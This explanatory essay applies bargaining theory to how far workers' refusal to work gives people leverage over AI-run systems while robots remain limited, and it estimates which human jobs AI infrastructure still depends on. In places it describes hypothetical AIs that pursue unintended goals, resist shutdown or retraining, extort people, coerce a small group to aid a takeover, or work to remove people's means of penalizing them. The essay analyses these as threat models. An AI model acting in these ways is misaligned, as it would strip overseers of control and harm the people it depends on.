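# Withholding Human Labor as Leverage over AI-Run Systems While Robots Are Immature

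## How refusing work can count in a bargain with AI systems

Suppose an AI system runs a logistics network, setting routes, ordering stock, assigning lorries and paying suppliers. People still do much of the physical work. Technicians replace worn conveyor parts, free jammed sorting machines and maintain the power supply. The technicians stop work, hoping the disruption will win them better terms. Little changes for some hours, but then faults accumulate, parcels back up at the sorting centers, and the network delivers less each day. The technicians' prospects depend on how much the network can deliver without them, how long they can live without pay, and how soon robots could do their jobs.

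The network is an AI-run system, meaning that AI makes most of the decisions, whether for its own goals or for human owners. Such systems may need human labor for some time, because software that plans and manages has advanced faster than machines that repair, lift and install. While that gap lasts, people who do the physical work may have leverage, meaning they can improve their terms by making the other side worse off if there is no agreement. Economists have studied this kind of power since long before AI, mostly in disputes between unions and firms, and their theory applies here with some adjustments.

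### Three possible opponents

The technicians' dispute differs depending on whose goals the system serves. In one case, the AI pursues goals that nobody intended it to have and controls enough of the network to act on them. The stoppage then deprives it of electricity, spare parts and working machines. In return for going back to work, people may want much more than wages. They may want the AI to accept correction, or to leave them land and energy.

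In another case, the AI does what its owners want, and they use it to cut workers' pay or prepare to replace them. This is a labor dispute in which the manager is an AI. When the workers refuse to work, the owners lose revenue and still have to answer to creditors, customers and courts.

The remaining case is a small group that uses AI to seize or keep political power. Here the labor of soldiers, police and officials matters, as well as that of technicians. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and that these people can question or refuse orders. They also expect AI to weaken this check by automating much of the security apparatus.

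According to Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, if the AI is only a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it, and what matters is how much those people care about everyone else. But these people differ in how they can respond to a refusal. Owners can usually settle by paying more. A group that has seized power may face prison if it gives way, so it has far less to offer and more reason to respond with force.

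### Bargaining without a negotiating table

An AI with its own goals can be in a bargain with workers even if it never meets a union or makes a formal offer. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) includes tacit bargaining, in which adversaries watch each other's behavior and consider what expectations their own actions create. In the logistics network, the technicians stop work, and the AI responds by rerouting parcels, raising the night-shift bonus or ordering robots earlier than planned. The technicians then use these responses to decide whether to continue the stoppage.

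Mohseni models humans and AI as two bargaining parties. Bargaining theory applies only if the parties can have different preferences, each can affect what the other gets, and the division between them depends on what each would get if cooperation stopped. An AI has preferences in this sense if its behavior reliably favors some outcomes over others. The theory doesn't require communication between the parties or a view about whether an AI has experiences.

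The third requirement is the hardest to meet. The technicians would have no reason to expect a concession from an AI that ignored the losses from a stoppage or could not trace them to the refusal.

### What each side gets without a deal

The standard theory of bargaining begins with the mathematician John Nash, whose paper *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) lists negotiation between an employer and a labor union among its examples. Nash assumed two highly rational parties with equal bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of the other's preferences. He singled out the outcome in which they do not cooperate, now called the disagreement point or threat point. This is what each side gets if bargaining fails.

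Nash then laid down conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. No other available settlement should be better for both sides. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen should not change the settlement. If the two sides' positions are symmetrical, the result should be too. Because the units used to measure each side's satisfaction are arbitrary, the only rule that meets these conditions is to maximize the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If the parties can pay each other in money, and each values money in proportion to its amount, this rule gives both sides the same gain.

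In an invented example, the network produces 100 units of value when its human technicians and the AI cooperate. Without a deal, the technicians get 10 from a strike fund and odd jobs, and the AI gets 40 from stockpiles and machines that have not yet broken down. Agreement therefore adds 50, and if the two sides split that gain equally, the technicians end with 35 and the AI with 65. If robots improve until the AI can get 70 without the technicians, agreement adds only 20, and an equal split leaves the technicians with 20 and the AI with 80. The technicians do the same work and bargain as well as before, but they get 15 less because the AI loses less when they stop working.

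In general, if people's fallback is *h* and the AI's is *a*, people get

*h* + (100 − *h* − *a*)/2 = 50 + (*h* − *a*)/2.

People's bargaining power depends only on the gap between the two sides' fallbacks, meaning what each would get without a deal. A stoppage that lowers the AI's fallback by 20 units helps people as long as it lowers theirs by less than 20. A self-sufficient AI, one with enough physical infrastructure to maintain and multiply itself if all humans were gone, might lose nothing from a stoppage, and people's labor would then give them no leverage. Long before that, an AI that expects better robots cannot credibly promise to keep paying people 35 units when 20 would be enough, which economists call a commitment problem.

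The 1950 theory does not directly cover strikes, because Nash treated a case in which neither party could affect the other's well-being without its consent, and a strike does. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes the extended game in two steps. Each side first binds itself to a course of action that it will follow if there is no agreement. The two threats together fix the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain from there. In the example, people look for the action that maximizes *h* − *a*, and the AI looks for the one that minimizes it. The commitment matters because the threat of a long strike does not move the disagreement point if the AI has good reason to think that the technicians will be back by Friday.

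### Robots during the dispute and robots after it

A fallback of 70 may be what the AI gets while the dispute lasts, because robots keep the parcels moving, or what it gets by dismissing the technicians for good and installing robots in their place. Economists call the first an inside option and the second an outside option. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains the difference with the sale of a house. The seller's inside option is the pleasure of living in the house while she haggles. Her outside option is a firm offer from another buyer, and taking it ends the talks.

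*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) links Nash's rule to models in which the parties take turns making offers. In one model the parties want to settle because they lose by waiting, and in the other because the talks might break down. As these pressures become very small, the outcomes of both models approach Nash's solution, provided the disagreement point is chosen correctly. For a strike, according to the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues, the correct disagreement point is what each side receives during the strike, which is its inside option.

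An outside option, by contrast, affects the bargain only if it is worth more to its holder than what they would get from the bargain anyway. Take the original case, in which the AI gets 40 during a stoppage and would settle for 65. If permanently replacing the technicians with robots is worth 60 to the AI, its threat to do so is not credible, because it does better by settling. If replacement is worth 70, the threat is credible, and people must leave the AI 70 and keep 30.

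| What the robots can do | AI's payoff during the dispute | AI's payoff from permanent replacement | People get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 40 | under 65 | 35 | 65 |
| Replace technicians for good, but only after the dispute | 40 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Keep the network running during the dispute | 70 | 70 or less | 20 | 80 |

The technicians lose 5 units if robots worth 70 can only take over later, and 15 if the robots can fill in at once. A modest machine already in the building may therefore affect the terms of the next agreement more than a better one that takes a year to install.

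The rule about outside options is less secure than the arithmetic suggests because, as Binmore and colleagues note, it depends on who can leave and when. In their main model, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing the other side's offer. If a party can instead leave as soon as the other side refuses its own offer, as in fast dealing by telephone, several outcomes become possible, and in some of them an otherwise empty threat to leave works. An AI that can sign contracts with replacement suppliers within seconds may be closer to this second case.

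Patience also affects the split. The two sides gain equally only if delay hurts them equally. If the technicians discount the future three times as steeply as the AI does, they get a quarter of the 50 units that agreement adds, and end with 22.5 instead of 35. Muthoo notes that, in practice, a large strike fund lowers a union's cost of holding out, and a large inventory lowers the firm's. An AI has no rent to pay, but its owners may have loans to repay and its customers may leave.

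### Ways of refusing work

In a strike, the technicians stop all work but intend to return. In a partial refusal, they do some tasks and decline others. For example, they might repair conveyors but decline to install robots meant to replace technicians. In a work-to-rule, they do exactly what the written procedures require, so the network loses the shortcuts and favors that its normal speed depended on.

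A milder option than a strike is the holdout, in which a contract expires and people keep working at the old pay while talks continue. Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, drew attention to holdouts as a common feature of American collective bargaining. In their analysis, a union chooses between a holdout and a strike, and strikes become more likely after real wages drop or unemployment declines. This fits the theory reasonably well, because a low old wage makes it less attractive to keep working under the old contract.

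A partial refusal can win more than a full strike. Suppose a work-to-rule lets the technicians keep 30 units of pay while the AI's payoff falls to 55. The gap between the fallbacks is then 25, against 30 in a full strike, and the technicians would get 37.5 instead of 35. But the AI, or its owners, can respond by locking the technicians out, which returns the fallbacks to the full-strike levels of 10 and 40. A partial refusal therefore works best where the other side cannot easily shut out those who take part, perhaps because it needs the work they are still doing.

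Resignation ends the relationship, so it is an outside option. The option to resign helps workers who stay only if they could believably choose to leave. In Muthoo's example, an employee who earns £65,001 cannot get a raise by showing an offer of £65,000. For the technicians, a job elsewhere worth 30 changes nothing, but the AI must match one worth 45 or lose them.

Withholding labor leaves the equipment intact, so strikers can resume work on the day of a settlement. Sabotage destroys things that a settlement cannot restore, such as transformers, and so reduces the 100 units that the parties were bargaining over. It is also a crime almost everywhere, and it gives the other side a reason to use force.

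Whatever form of refusal they choose, workers must also act together, because interchangeable suppliers who bargain separately undercut one another. In Mohseni's model, they do so until each gets only its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get without a deal.

### Dependence where nobody strikes

Leverage may also affect how institutions behave when no one is refusing to work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they could not run without human labor and thought. People influence these institutions openly by voting, buying and striking, but the paper suggests that the institutions' dependence on people may matter even more. Labor has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and most people can buy what they need because they can sell useful work. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials,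 which gave rulers a motive to provide schools and extend political rights. If AI supplies the work instead, that motive weakens, and unions lose leverage because employers can use AI in place of their members.

The paper offers rentier states as a comparison. Their governments live on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but it concerns dependence on taxes more than dependence on labor, and it cannot show how much either kind of dependence contributed to the good conduct of other states.

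A more serious difficulty is that slaveholders also depended heavily on labor. The paper acknowledges that institutions reliant on people have committed atrocities, though it holds that this reliance limited the harm. The bargaining example helps explain how a stronger party can abuse workers it needs. Suppose the stronger party still gets only 40 without the workers, but punishes refusal so harshly that their fallback falls from 10 to −60. The equal-gain rule then gives the workers nothing and the stronger party all 100, although it needs them as much as before. Being needed protects people only if they can bear the consequences of refusing. A group that seized power with AI would have strong reason to make those consequences worse, and AI surveillance might make that easier.

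Kulveit and colleagues base their forecast mainly on AI that matches or exceeds human cognition. Physical work could take longer to automate, in which case the logistics network's planners and clerks would lose their leverage well before its technicians did.

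## The human work that AI systems still need

The technicians in the logistics network do only a small part of the work that keeps it going. Other people generate its electricity, cool the data centers where its AI runs, make its spare parts and mine the copper in its cables. Most of them work for other employers and serve many other customers. How much leverage people have over an AI-run system depends on which of these jobs it needs and how long it could last if people stopped doing them.

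### What would make an AI self-sufficient

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone that she hoped would be clearer than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. To meet it, AI systems must be able to keep copying themselves indefinitely, not merely survive, after every person has died. They would need infrastructure including chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

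AGI is a matter of ability, but self-sufficiency also depends on what has already been built and deployed. An AI might be able to run every power station through robots while people still did the work. Cotra thinks that if those people all died, the AI might struggle to build and deploy enough robots to maintain the grid, though she allows that it could find a creative solution. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin had earlier suggested a similar test for AGI. As Coinlive reports it, an AI passes if it could continue civilization from inside robot bodies after all humans had disappeared. Unlike Cotra's test, Buterin's assumes that the robot bodies already exist.

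A self-sufficient AI could still be very inefficient. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds that a sector of the economy might cross. At "adequacy", machines can produce something without any people, however slowly. No major sector meets this standard today. If nobody could do farm work, for example, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and nothing would be harvested. At "parity", removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, and Cotra places this well past the point where AI is barely self-sufficient.

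People would therefore keep some leverage after AI became self-sufficient. An AI industry that had only just reached adequacy could survive if everyone refused to work, but its output would collapse. Even at parity, people would probably be better at many important tasks, and the AI would lose a lot if they stopped working.

### How many people it takes

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans*, Cotra and Lee discuss weaker milestones, such as an AI population that a given number of people could sustain. Cotra asks Lee, a technology journalist, about a version with a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI can tell them what to do. She imagines millions of robots doing most of the physical work and people filling the gaps.

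Lee thinks a thousand people would be far too few, because the work robots can't do is spread all over the world. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a fiber-optic cable, and someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile to do the 1% of the work that its robots can't. He first says such a society would need tens of millions of people, and later says he doesn't know whether the number is in the millions or hundreds of millions.

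Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people, but nobody has worked out the actual number. She would like someone to map the whole chain of production behind AI, record what people and robots each do, and track how the human part shrinks. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a note inviting researchers to apply for funding, still lists the components of this chain as an open question.

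The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, counted 76 million energy workers in 2024. According to Power Peak Digest, 22.6 million of them worked in electricity generation, grids and storage. More than half of all energy workers have applied technical jobs, such as electrician, pipefitter or line worker, compared with a quarter of workers in the whole economy. The IEA found that current uses of AI do little to reduce the need for these technical workers, because their work is mostly manual.

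These totals can't directly replace Cotra's guess. The IEA's 76 million includes people who make vehicles and improve the energy efficiency of buildings, but excludes most of the people who make chips or drive trains. The electricity workers also supply homes, hospitals and steelworks. Assigning AI a share of these workers in proportion to the power it uses would undercount the workers it needs, because a grid could not run on that share of its staff. A power line from a dam to a data center needs a repair crew whether or not it also serves houses.

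On the other hand, systems normally have more staff than the minimum they need to run. *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020) reports that utilities ran the grid with skeleton crews during the COVID-19 pandemic, although electricity use was also unusually low in some places. A crew that can keep a system going for a month may be too small to keep it going for years, because some maintenance can wait but not forever.

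Emergency plans may already contain parts of the map that Cotra wants. According to *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015), American health authorities have urged organizations to work out the minimum staff their vital operations need.

### How soon people would be missed

Depending on the job, a work stoppage can take anywhere from less than a day to a year to be noticed outside the workplace. The table gives rough estimates of that delay for the main links in the chain, assuming that everyone who does the job stops and nobody replaces them. The times for parts, chips and metals are inferences from how long equipment and stocks last.

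| Link | What people do | When their absence is felt |
|---|---|---|
| Grid control | Control-room staff correct faults and restart the grid after a blackout | Within minutes of a serious fault |
| Power stations | Operators answer alarms, and mechanics repair boilers, turbines and pumps | Within hours at many coal plants |
| Data centers | Technicians maintain cooling and backup power and replace failed servers | Within minutes or hours of a cooling failure, otherwise gradually |
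| Power lines and cables | Line workers and cable crews repair damage | After the next storm or break |
| Transport | Drivers, train crews and dockers move fuel and parts | Within a day where fuel has to arrive continuously, otherwise when stocks run out |
| Parts and machinery | Machinists and assemblers make pumps, motors and transformers | After months or years, when spares run out |
| Chip plants | Technicians and engineers run and repair the production machines | New chips stop first, and existing ones wear out over years |
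| Mines | Miners and mechanics extract coal, metals and quartz | When stocks run out, which is likely to be soonest for coal |

A grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment, and automatic controls do much of this because people are too slow. On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the outage to a combination of faults, including oscillations and poor voltage control. The collapse took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. S&P Global reports that automatic defenses activated but couldn't prevent it.

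The blackout was unrelated to any strike, and operators were at their desks throughout. It shows how quickly a grid can fail and why it needs people to restore it. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A grid without staff might run normally until the first fault that its automatic controls could not handle, and then stay down.

Many power stations would shut down before such a fault occurred. The Straight Dope's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails* estimates, based on long experience in control rooms, that coal plants need an operator to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. National Geographic estimates that fossil-fuel plants would run for a day or less if fuel stopped arriving. These times are rough, because both sources are popular articles about a world without people and the controls at coal plants vary widely.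 Solar panels and wind turbines need no fuel deliveries, but people still have to repair them.

Backup power can keep sites running for a limited time. Telecommunications sites usually have batteries that last four to eight hours, and data centers often have their own generators, as Practical Engineering (2022) explains. The generators run only until their fuel is gone, and they do not help if the cooling breaks down.

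In November 2025, several cooling units failed at a data center in Aurora, Illinois, that serves the futures exchange operator CME, and for about 11 hours traders could not get prices for a number of futures. Staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, according to Awesome Capital's *CME data center shutdown attributable to human error* (2025). The building never lost power, as Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* reports, and the company that runs it sent in engineers and extra equipment to restore the cooling. Although people fixed the problem, human error had caused it, so the incident is also an argument for automating the procedure.

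A failure at Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) helps show which tasks need someone on site. A fault in a backup power unit stopped every chiller and water pump, and the computer room overheated. Staff shut down computers to reduce the load, traced the fault to a blown inverter, switched the affected circuits to a direct grid supply and restarted the cooling. An AI could shut down computers through software, and with suitable sensors and switches it might do much of the rest, but replacing the inverter would still require a person or a capable robot in the room.

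A factory stoppage would affect customers much later, because they already have working machines and some spares. *AI industrial takeoff*, an analysis of how fast a fully automated economy could grow, gives waits for new equipment ranging from weeks for standard machines to more than a year for specialized ones. If a factory that makes specialized parts stopped work, its customers might have little trouble until their spares ran out, but they could then wait more than a year for the next part even after work resumed.

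Chips last longer still, with a life of about five to seven years for the processors that run AI, according to the research group AI Impacts. A data center with chips of evenly mixed ages would lose 14% to 20% of its original stock each year if no new ones arrived.

Some accounts argue that AI depends on people mainly through the chip industry. In *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng points to plants that cost $20 billion to $40 billion each, a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, and know-how that exists only in people's heads. AI does depend on this industry, but existing chips would keep working for years without it. *Counting AGIs* says a major disruption to chip production could hold AI capabilities at the same level for years. That would help people who want to slow AI down much more than workers who need a settlement before their strike fund runs out. A stoppage at power stations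 could shut down the existing chips within days.

### How much of the work needs hands

The times above don't measure how much human work there is to replace. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, studies this question using input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. In the longer series behind the article, he works out which jobs an automated economy would need if its purpose were to build more of itself. He assumes current production methods, with robots and chips in place of human workers. Consumer goods and most services almost disappear from this economy, while construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industries expand.

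He then uses O*NET, an American database of occupations, to divide the jobs into detailed activities. He weights each activity by the number of people who do it and sorts the activities by what a machine would need in order to do them.

| Kind of work | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary in this economy, or suitable for a remote worker | A little over half |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% |
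| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% |
| Moving around and using manual dexterity | 33% |

Half of the manual work is in factories, where engineers can control the surroundings and automation has already gone furthest. Another 32% is field work in varied outdoor places. The remaining 18%, or about 6% of all the labor, is maintenance and repair. Binder considers maintenance particularly hard to automate because breakdowns don't follow a routine and repairs often require dexterity in cramped spaces.

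This last group matters far more to workers' leverage than its size suggests, because it includes many of the people whose absence would disrupt an AI-run system first, such as those who fix turbines and chillers. Factory workers do almost three times as much of the manual work, but their customers can often use stockpiled goods for months.

Binder devised this classification himself, and he calls its three groups approximate because factory workers also repair machines and much maintenance is routine servicing. He did not assess construction tasks one by one. His breakdown also assumes AGI, so the share of work that needs people today is more than a third. Jobs also combine different tasks, so an electrician who spends half the day on paperwork still has to be on site for the other half.

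The economy in the model also uses American production methods from 2017 and grows as fast as it can, which takes many builders and machinists. An AI population that only wanted to keep running would need fewer of them, and maintenance would probably make up a larger share of its work.

Binder argues that a few tasks that resist automation would not slow growth much. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, because people who had lost their jobs in the other 19 could switch to it. This is reasonable if they are willing, but if they refuse and production cannot continue without that task, the other 19 stop too. Similarly, mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even much higher mining costs would barely slow growth, but a factory with no copper cannot make motors.

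### Borderline cases

Suppose robots can keep an AI's power stations and data centers running for good, but cannot build new ones. This AI can survive without people, but it fails Cotra's test because it cannot keep adding copies indefinitely. It could fit more copies onto the same chips by making its software more efficient, but Cotra expects such gains to run out. If people stopped working, it would keep its current output and lose only the chance to expand. People's leverage would depend on how much the AI or its owners cared about growth, which might be a great deal if rivals were expanding.

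An AI that lives off existing stocks also fails the test, though it might last for years. It can run only until the first essential supply runs out. If it has chips for six years, spare parts for two years and fuel for ten days, it can run for ten days unless it finds another source of power. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI could use human infrastructure until it became self-sufficient. That is plausible while people keep the infrastructure working, but a general refusal to work would end that support.

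AI Impacts similarly argues that an AI that killed everyone before it could replace them would be risking its own survival on skills it had never tried. It could practice first, but people would be more likely to notice it practicing chipmaking or grid maintenance than hiding its goals. One reader objected that the argument overlooks obvious ways for an AI to ease these problems. The objection has some force for a strike, since an AI that expected one could order extra fuel and spare parts without doing anything unusual.

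The last case is an AI that needs a thousand willing people. By Cotra's definition it is not self-sufficient, because it would fail if everyone died. Yet most people would have no leverage over it. If a million people could do the work, 99.9% of them could refuse and the AI would still have enough. If it needed 30 million of 60 million capable people, it would run short once more than half refused. The thousand who kept working would have a great deal of leverage, since the AI could not replace them while everyone else stayed away.

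The people AI systems still need might not be free to withhold their labor. Cotra notes that once only thousands or hundreds of people are needed, an AI trying to take over might be able to rely on a small group it had coerced or won over. She also thinks it plausible that AI systems could control the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

Cotra expects a period before AI is clearly self-sufficient when people still do scattered tasks and nobody knows how easily those people could be replaced. Workers and AI would then have to bargain without knowing how badly a stoppage would disrupt the AI, and they might find out only when one happens.

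## When dependence on workers gives them a better bargain

Nobody knows how much human work AI systems need, but the fact that they need some can seem reassuring. If an AI depends on people, it might have to treat them well. Mohseni finds versions of this hope among economists, legal scholars and heads of AI companies. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, for example, holds that people keep their bargaining power in labor markets and politics while they remain indispensable. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

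1. AI systems will go on needing work that only people can do.
2. An AI that needs this work will be willing to pay for it.
3. The most it would pay is enough to leave people at least as well off as they were before AI.
4. People can get it to pay that much, or close to it.
5. The payment will reach people in general, not just a few of them.

How long AI will need people depends mainly on robots. The rest of the argument is about bargaining, and it can fail while the AI still needs people. In the logistics network, the technicians settled for 35 units because they would have had only 10 without a deal. If they earned 45 before the AI arrived, they are now worse off, even though the AI needs them and they were right to accept.

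### The most an AI would pay

Mohseni's model compares what people get under an agreement to what they had before AI. People get a share *x* of one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials, and the AI keeps the rest.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Independence: the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human cooperation | Varies |
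| x̄ | The smallest share that keeps human labor, institutions and infrastructure going | 0.1 |
| x_h | The share that leaves people as well off as before AI | 0.2 |
| γ | The output the AI loses if bargaining fails and people impose costs on it, as a fraction of its full output | 0 at first |

Before AI, people had all the resources. AI makes the resources people hold more productive, so they can now live as well as before with less. If resources become five times as productive, people need only a fifth of them, so x_h is 0.2.

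Suppose the AI does not care about people at all. If it gives them a share *x* that is large enough to keep them working, it produces 1 − *x* of its full output. If it gives them nothing, it has all the resources but produces only θ. A deal therefore benefits the AI only if *x* is less than 1 − θ. People gain only if *x* is more than x_h, and they can keep working only if it is at least x̄. Some share meets all three conditions only if

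θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

In the example, the limit is 0.8. When θ is 0.5, any share between 0.2 and 0.5 leaves both sides better off. When θ is 0.7, the range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.85, the AI would give up at most 0.15, which is enough to keep people working but leaves them worse off than before the AI existed, even though it needs their work. Above 0.9, the AI would rather do without them.

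The condition does not depend on the AI's capability, because an AI that becomes ten times as capable gets ten times as much both with people's help and without it. A more capable AI with few robots could therefore offer people better terms than a less capable one with many.

People may also be able to penalize the AI in ways other than withholding their labor, and lawful ways might include fines, boycotts and court orders. These penalties, which Mohseni calls γ, lower the AI's fallback from θ to θ − γ, so it would give people up to 1 − θ + γ. With θ at 0.9 and γ at 0.15, it would concede as much as 0.25. But any share above 0.1 leaves it with less than it could produce if it had no dealings with people, which gives it a lasting reason to remove their means of penalizing it.

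Because γ is a fraction of the AI's output, a fixed loss matters less as the AI grows. Suppose people can impose a loss of 15 units. If the AI's full output is 100, γ is 0.15 and the limit on θ rises from 0.8 to 0.95. If its full output is 1,000, γ is 0.015 and the limit rises only to 0.815. Some losses would grow with the AI, however, such as the output lost when a court order closes a data center for a week.

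### What people actually get

This is the most an AI would pay. How much it actually pays also depends on bargaining power, which in the model includes advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people get either their fallback or what they can get from x̄, the bare minimum that keeps the work going, whichever is better for them.

This is true even if the AI can produce nothing without people. In the worked case, Mohseni's formula gives people with a share of 0.1 about 62% of their payoff before AI. A better fallback would help. If people could keep 80% of their old payoff without an agreement, they would refuse anything worse, and the AI would have to give them a share of about 0.14. But against an AI this strong, even a fallback equal to their old payoff would only get them that same payoff.

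Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. In 62.3% of them, the AI was dependent enough for a deal to leave both sides better off, but people facing an AI that did not care about them got such a deal in only 36.8%, because of differences in bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities. He also traced one path on which the AI gradually becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. On that path, people become worse off than before AI when θ is only about 0.34, below the limit of 0.67.

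Competition between AIs would help people. If several AIs want the same workers, who can work for only one of them, the AIs will raise their offers until the winner is no better off than the losers. With θ at 0.5, people would get half of all resources. But copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, might not bid against each other.

### Workers who can replace each other

Workers may compete too. Suppose two crews can each do a repair worth 50 units to the AI, and each would get 10 without the job. If one asks for 30, the other can win the work by asking for 29. They keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 10, which leaves the crew that does the repair no better off than the one that stays at home. If the second crew would get 14 without the job, the first can get up to 14, which is still well below 50. A repair worth more to the AI would not raise the price in either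 case.

Workers therefore have leverage when nobody can undercut them. They may have scarce skills, belong to a union that includes everyone who can do the job, or control a place that trade must pass through, as dockers sometimes do. An AI that could guide unskilled people through repairs, as in Cotra's thousand-person example, would make many more workers interchangeable.

The few who keep their leverage may do well while most people do badly. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control something the AI cannot do without, such as computing. They stay better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI does not care about them. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI must already care about them a good deal when θ is 0.5. But Mohseni assumed that the majority had less bargaining power and more to lose if talks failed. When he set both equal to the elite's, the majority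 needed no care at that point either. Being easy to replace is one reason to expect the majority to bargain from a weaker position, but the example only assumes that they do.

### What the model takes for granted

The limit on θ follows from a few lines of algebra and holds whichever bargaining rule the parties follow. Mohseni's forecast that people will lose their leverage is less secure, because he assumes that a more capable AI will also be more independent, bargain better, lose less from conflict and be able to do people more harm. He says explicitly that he has not shown any of this. He also allows that the AI's dependence on people need not end if new tasks for them keep appearing.

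Other simplifications matter for strikes in particular. In the model, the AI's productivity jumps from θ to its full level once people's share reaches x̄, but a real system would usually lose output gradually as workers left. The model also leaves out how long a stoppage lasts. A data center with full fuel tanks might have a θ near 1 for a day and near 0 a week later, so a long strike would threaten its AI far more than a short one. Mohseni does not estimate θ for any real system over either period.

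### Jobs that AI could do better itself

An AI might keep hiring people even if it were better than them at everything. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) bases this argument on comparative advantage, the principle that producers gain by specializing in work for which they give up the least. Computing power is limited, and people can work without it. In an example from Smith's 2026 repost of the essay, an AI can use the same computing power to produce $1,000 of value in a medical appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce $200 in that appointment, but she should still see the patient because the computing power produces more value in engineering.

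This is a good reason to expect θ to stay below 1, but it does not determine how far below. If these two jobs were the whole economy, the AI would produce $2,000 alone and $2,200 with the doctor's help, so θ would be about 0.91. The doctor adds $200, so nobody would pay her more than that. If she needed a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before, as in the worked case, she could not get it. Mohseni makes the same reply in general terms, arguing that what people add must be worth more than what they need and that they must offer something the AI cannot get from someone else.

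Smith expects human work to become more valuable as AI makes society richer. He imagines people readily paying $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. This would leave doctors better off only if their living costs did not rise just as much, and Smith recognizes that they might. People and AI both need energy, and if energy were the only limit on computing, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but the land and care they needed had become more valuable for other uses.

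In the repost, Smith stresses that he had called good jobs possible, not guaranteed, and he favors laws to stop data centers from taking too much energy and land. *On comparative advantage and AGI* also points out that comparative advantage does not ensure enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues that the principle's simplifying assumptions would fail in a world with strong AI.

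### Trade under law

Salib and Goldstein (2026) also rely on comparative advantage in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, but they would support it with legal rights. They argue that current law puts people and advanced AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would gain from peace. An AI company can shut down or retrain any system whose goals differ from its own, so the system has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Both sides could then gain more from many small trades than from a fight.

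In their example, an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own servers, but it would rather use its computing power to find primes and hire people to do the maintenance, perhaps paying them with a vaccine formula. Those workers would be in much the same position as the logistics technicians. Enforceable contracts would help them by letting them sue if the AI did not pay, but the AI could presumably also sue workers who broke a contract by walking out.

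Peace under such a system might still leave people with very little. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both gain from a peace that divides between them the 20% war would destroy. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 95%, people could expect only 4% from war, and the AI would concede at most 24%. Both sides would still prefer peace, but people might get barely more than 4%. Salib and Goldstein could count this as a success because they compare peace with war. Mohseni's baseline is life before AI, and in the worked case people need 20% to match it.

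Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights will do little good if human comparative advantage runs out. To delay that, they suggest attaching duties to the rights. An AI might face heavy penalties for improving itself without human oversight, or for getting better at a task that people still do more efficiently. The second duty would directly protect workers' leverage, but human-owned firms could still build better robots because the duty would apply only to AIs.

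Mohseni doubts that law can replace leverage for long. An AI that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, and someone would have to enforce the law against an AI that no longer needed people. If another AI enforced it, people would depend on how much that AI cared about them. If developers built the constraint into the AI, they would have solved the problem through alignment, which means making the AI's goals fit what people want.

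### AIs that want little from people

An AI that did not need people might leave them alone. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* and the discussion beneath it, Barnett (2024) argues that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier but also less useful. He compares them to hunter-gatherers, who rarely get in the way of anyone's goals today. He was answering Steven Byrnes's objection that AIs could band together and extort people, who would get worse terms as they had less to offer. Barnett accepts that extortion could happen, but he thinks AI would create enough wealth to leave people better off than if AI had never existed, perhaps in comfortable retirement. He says he has not fully defended this view.

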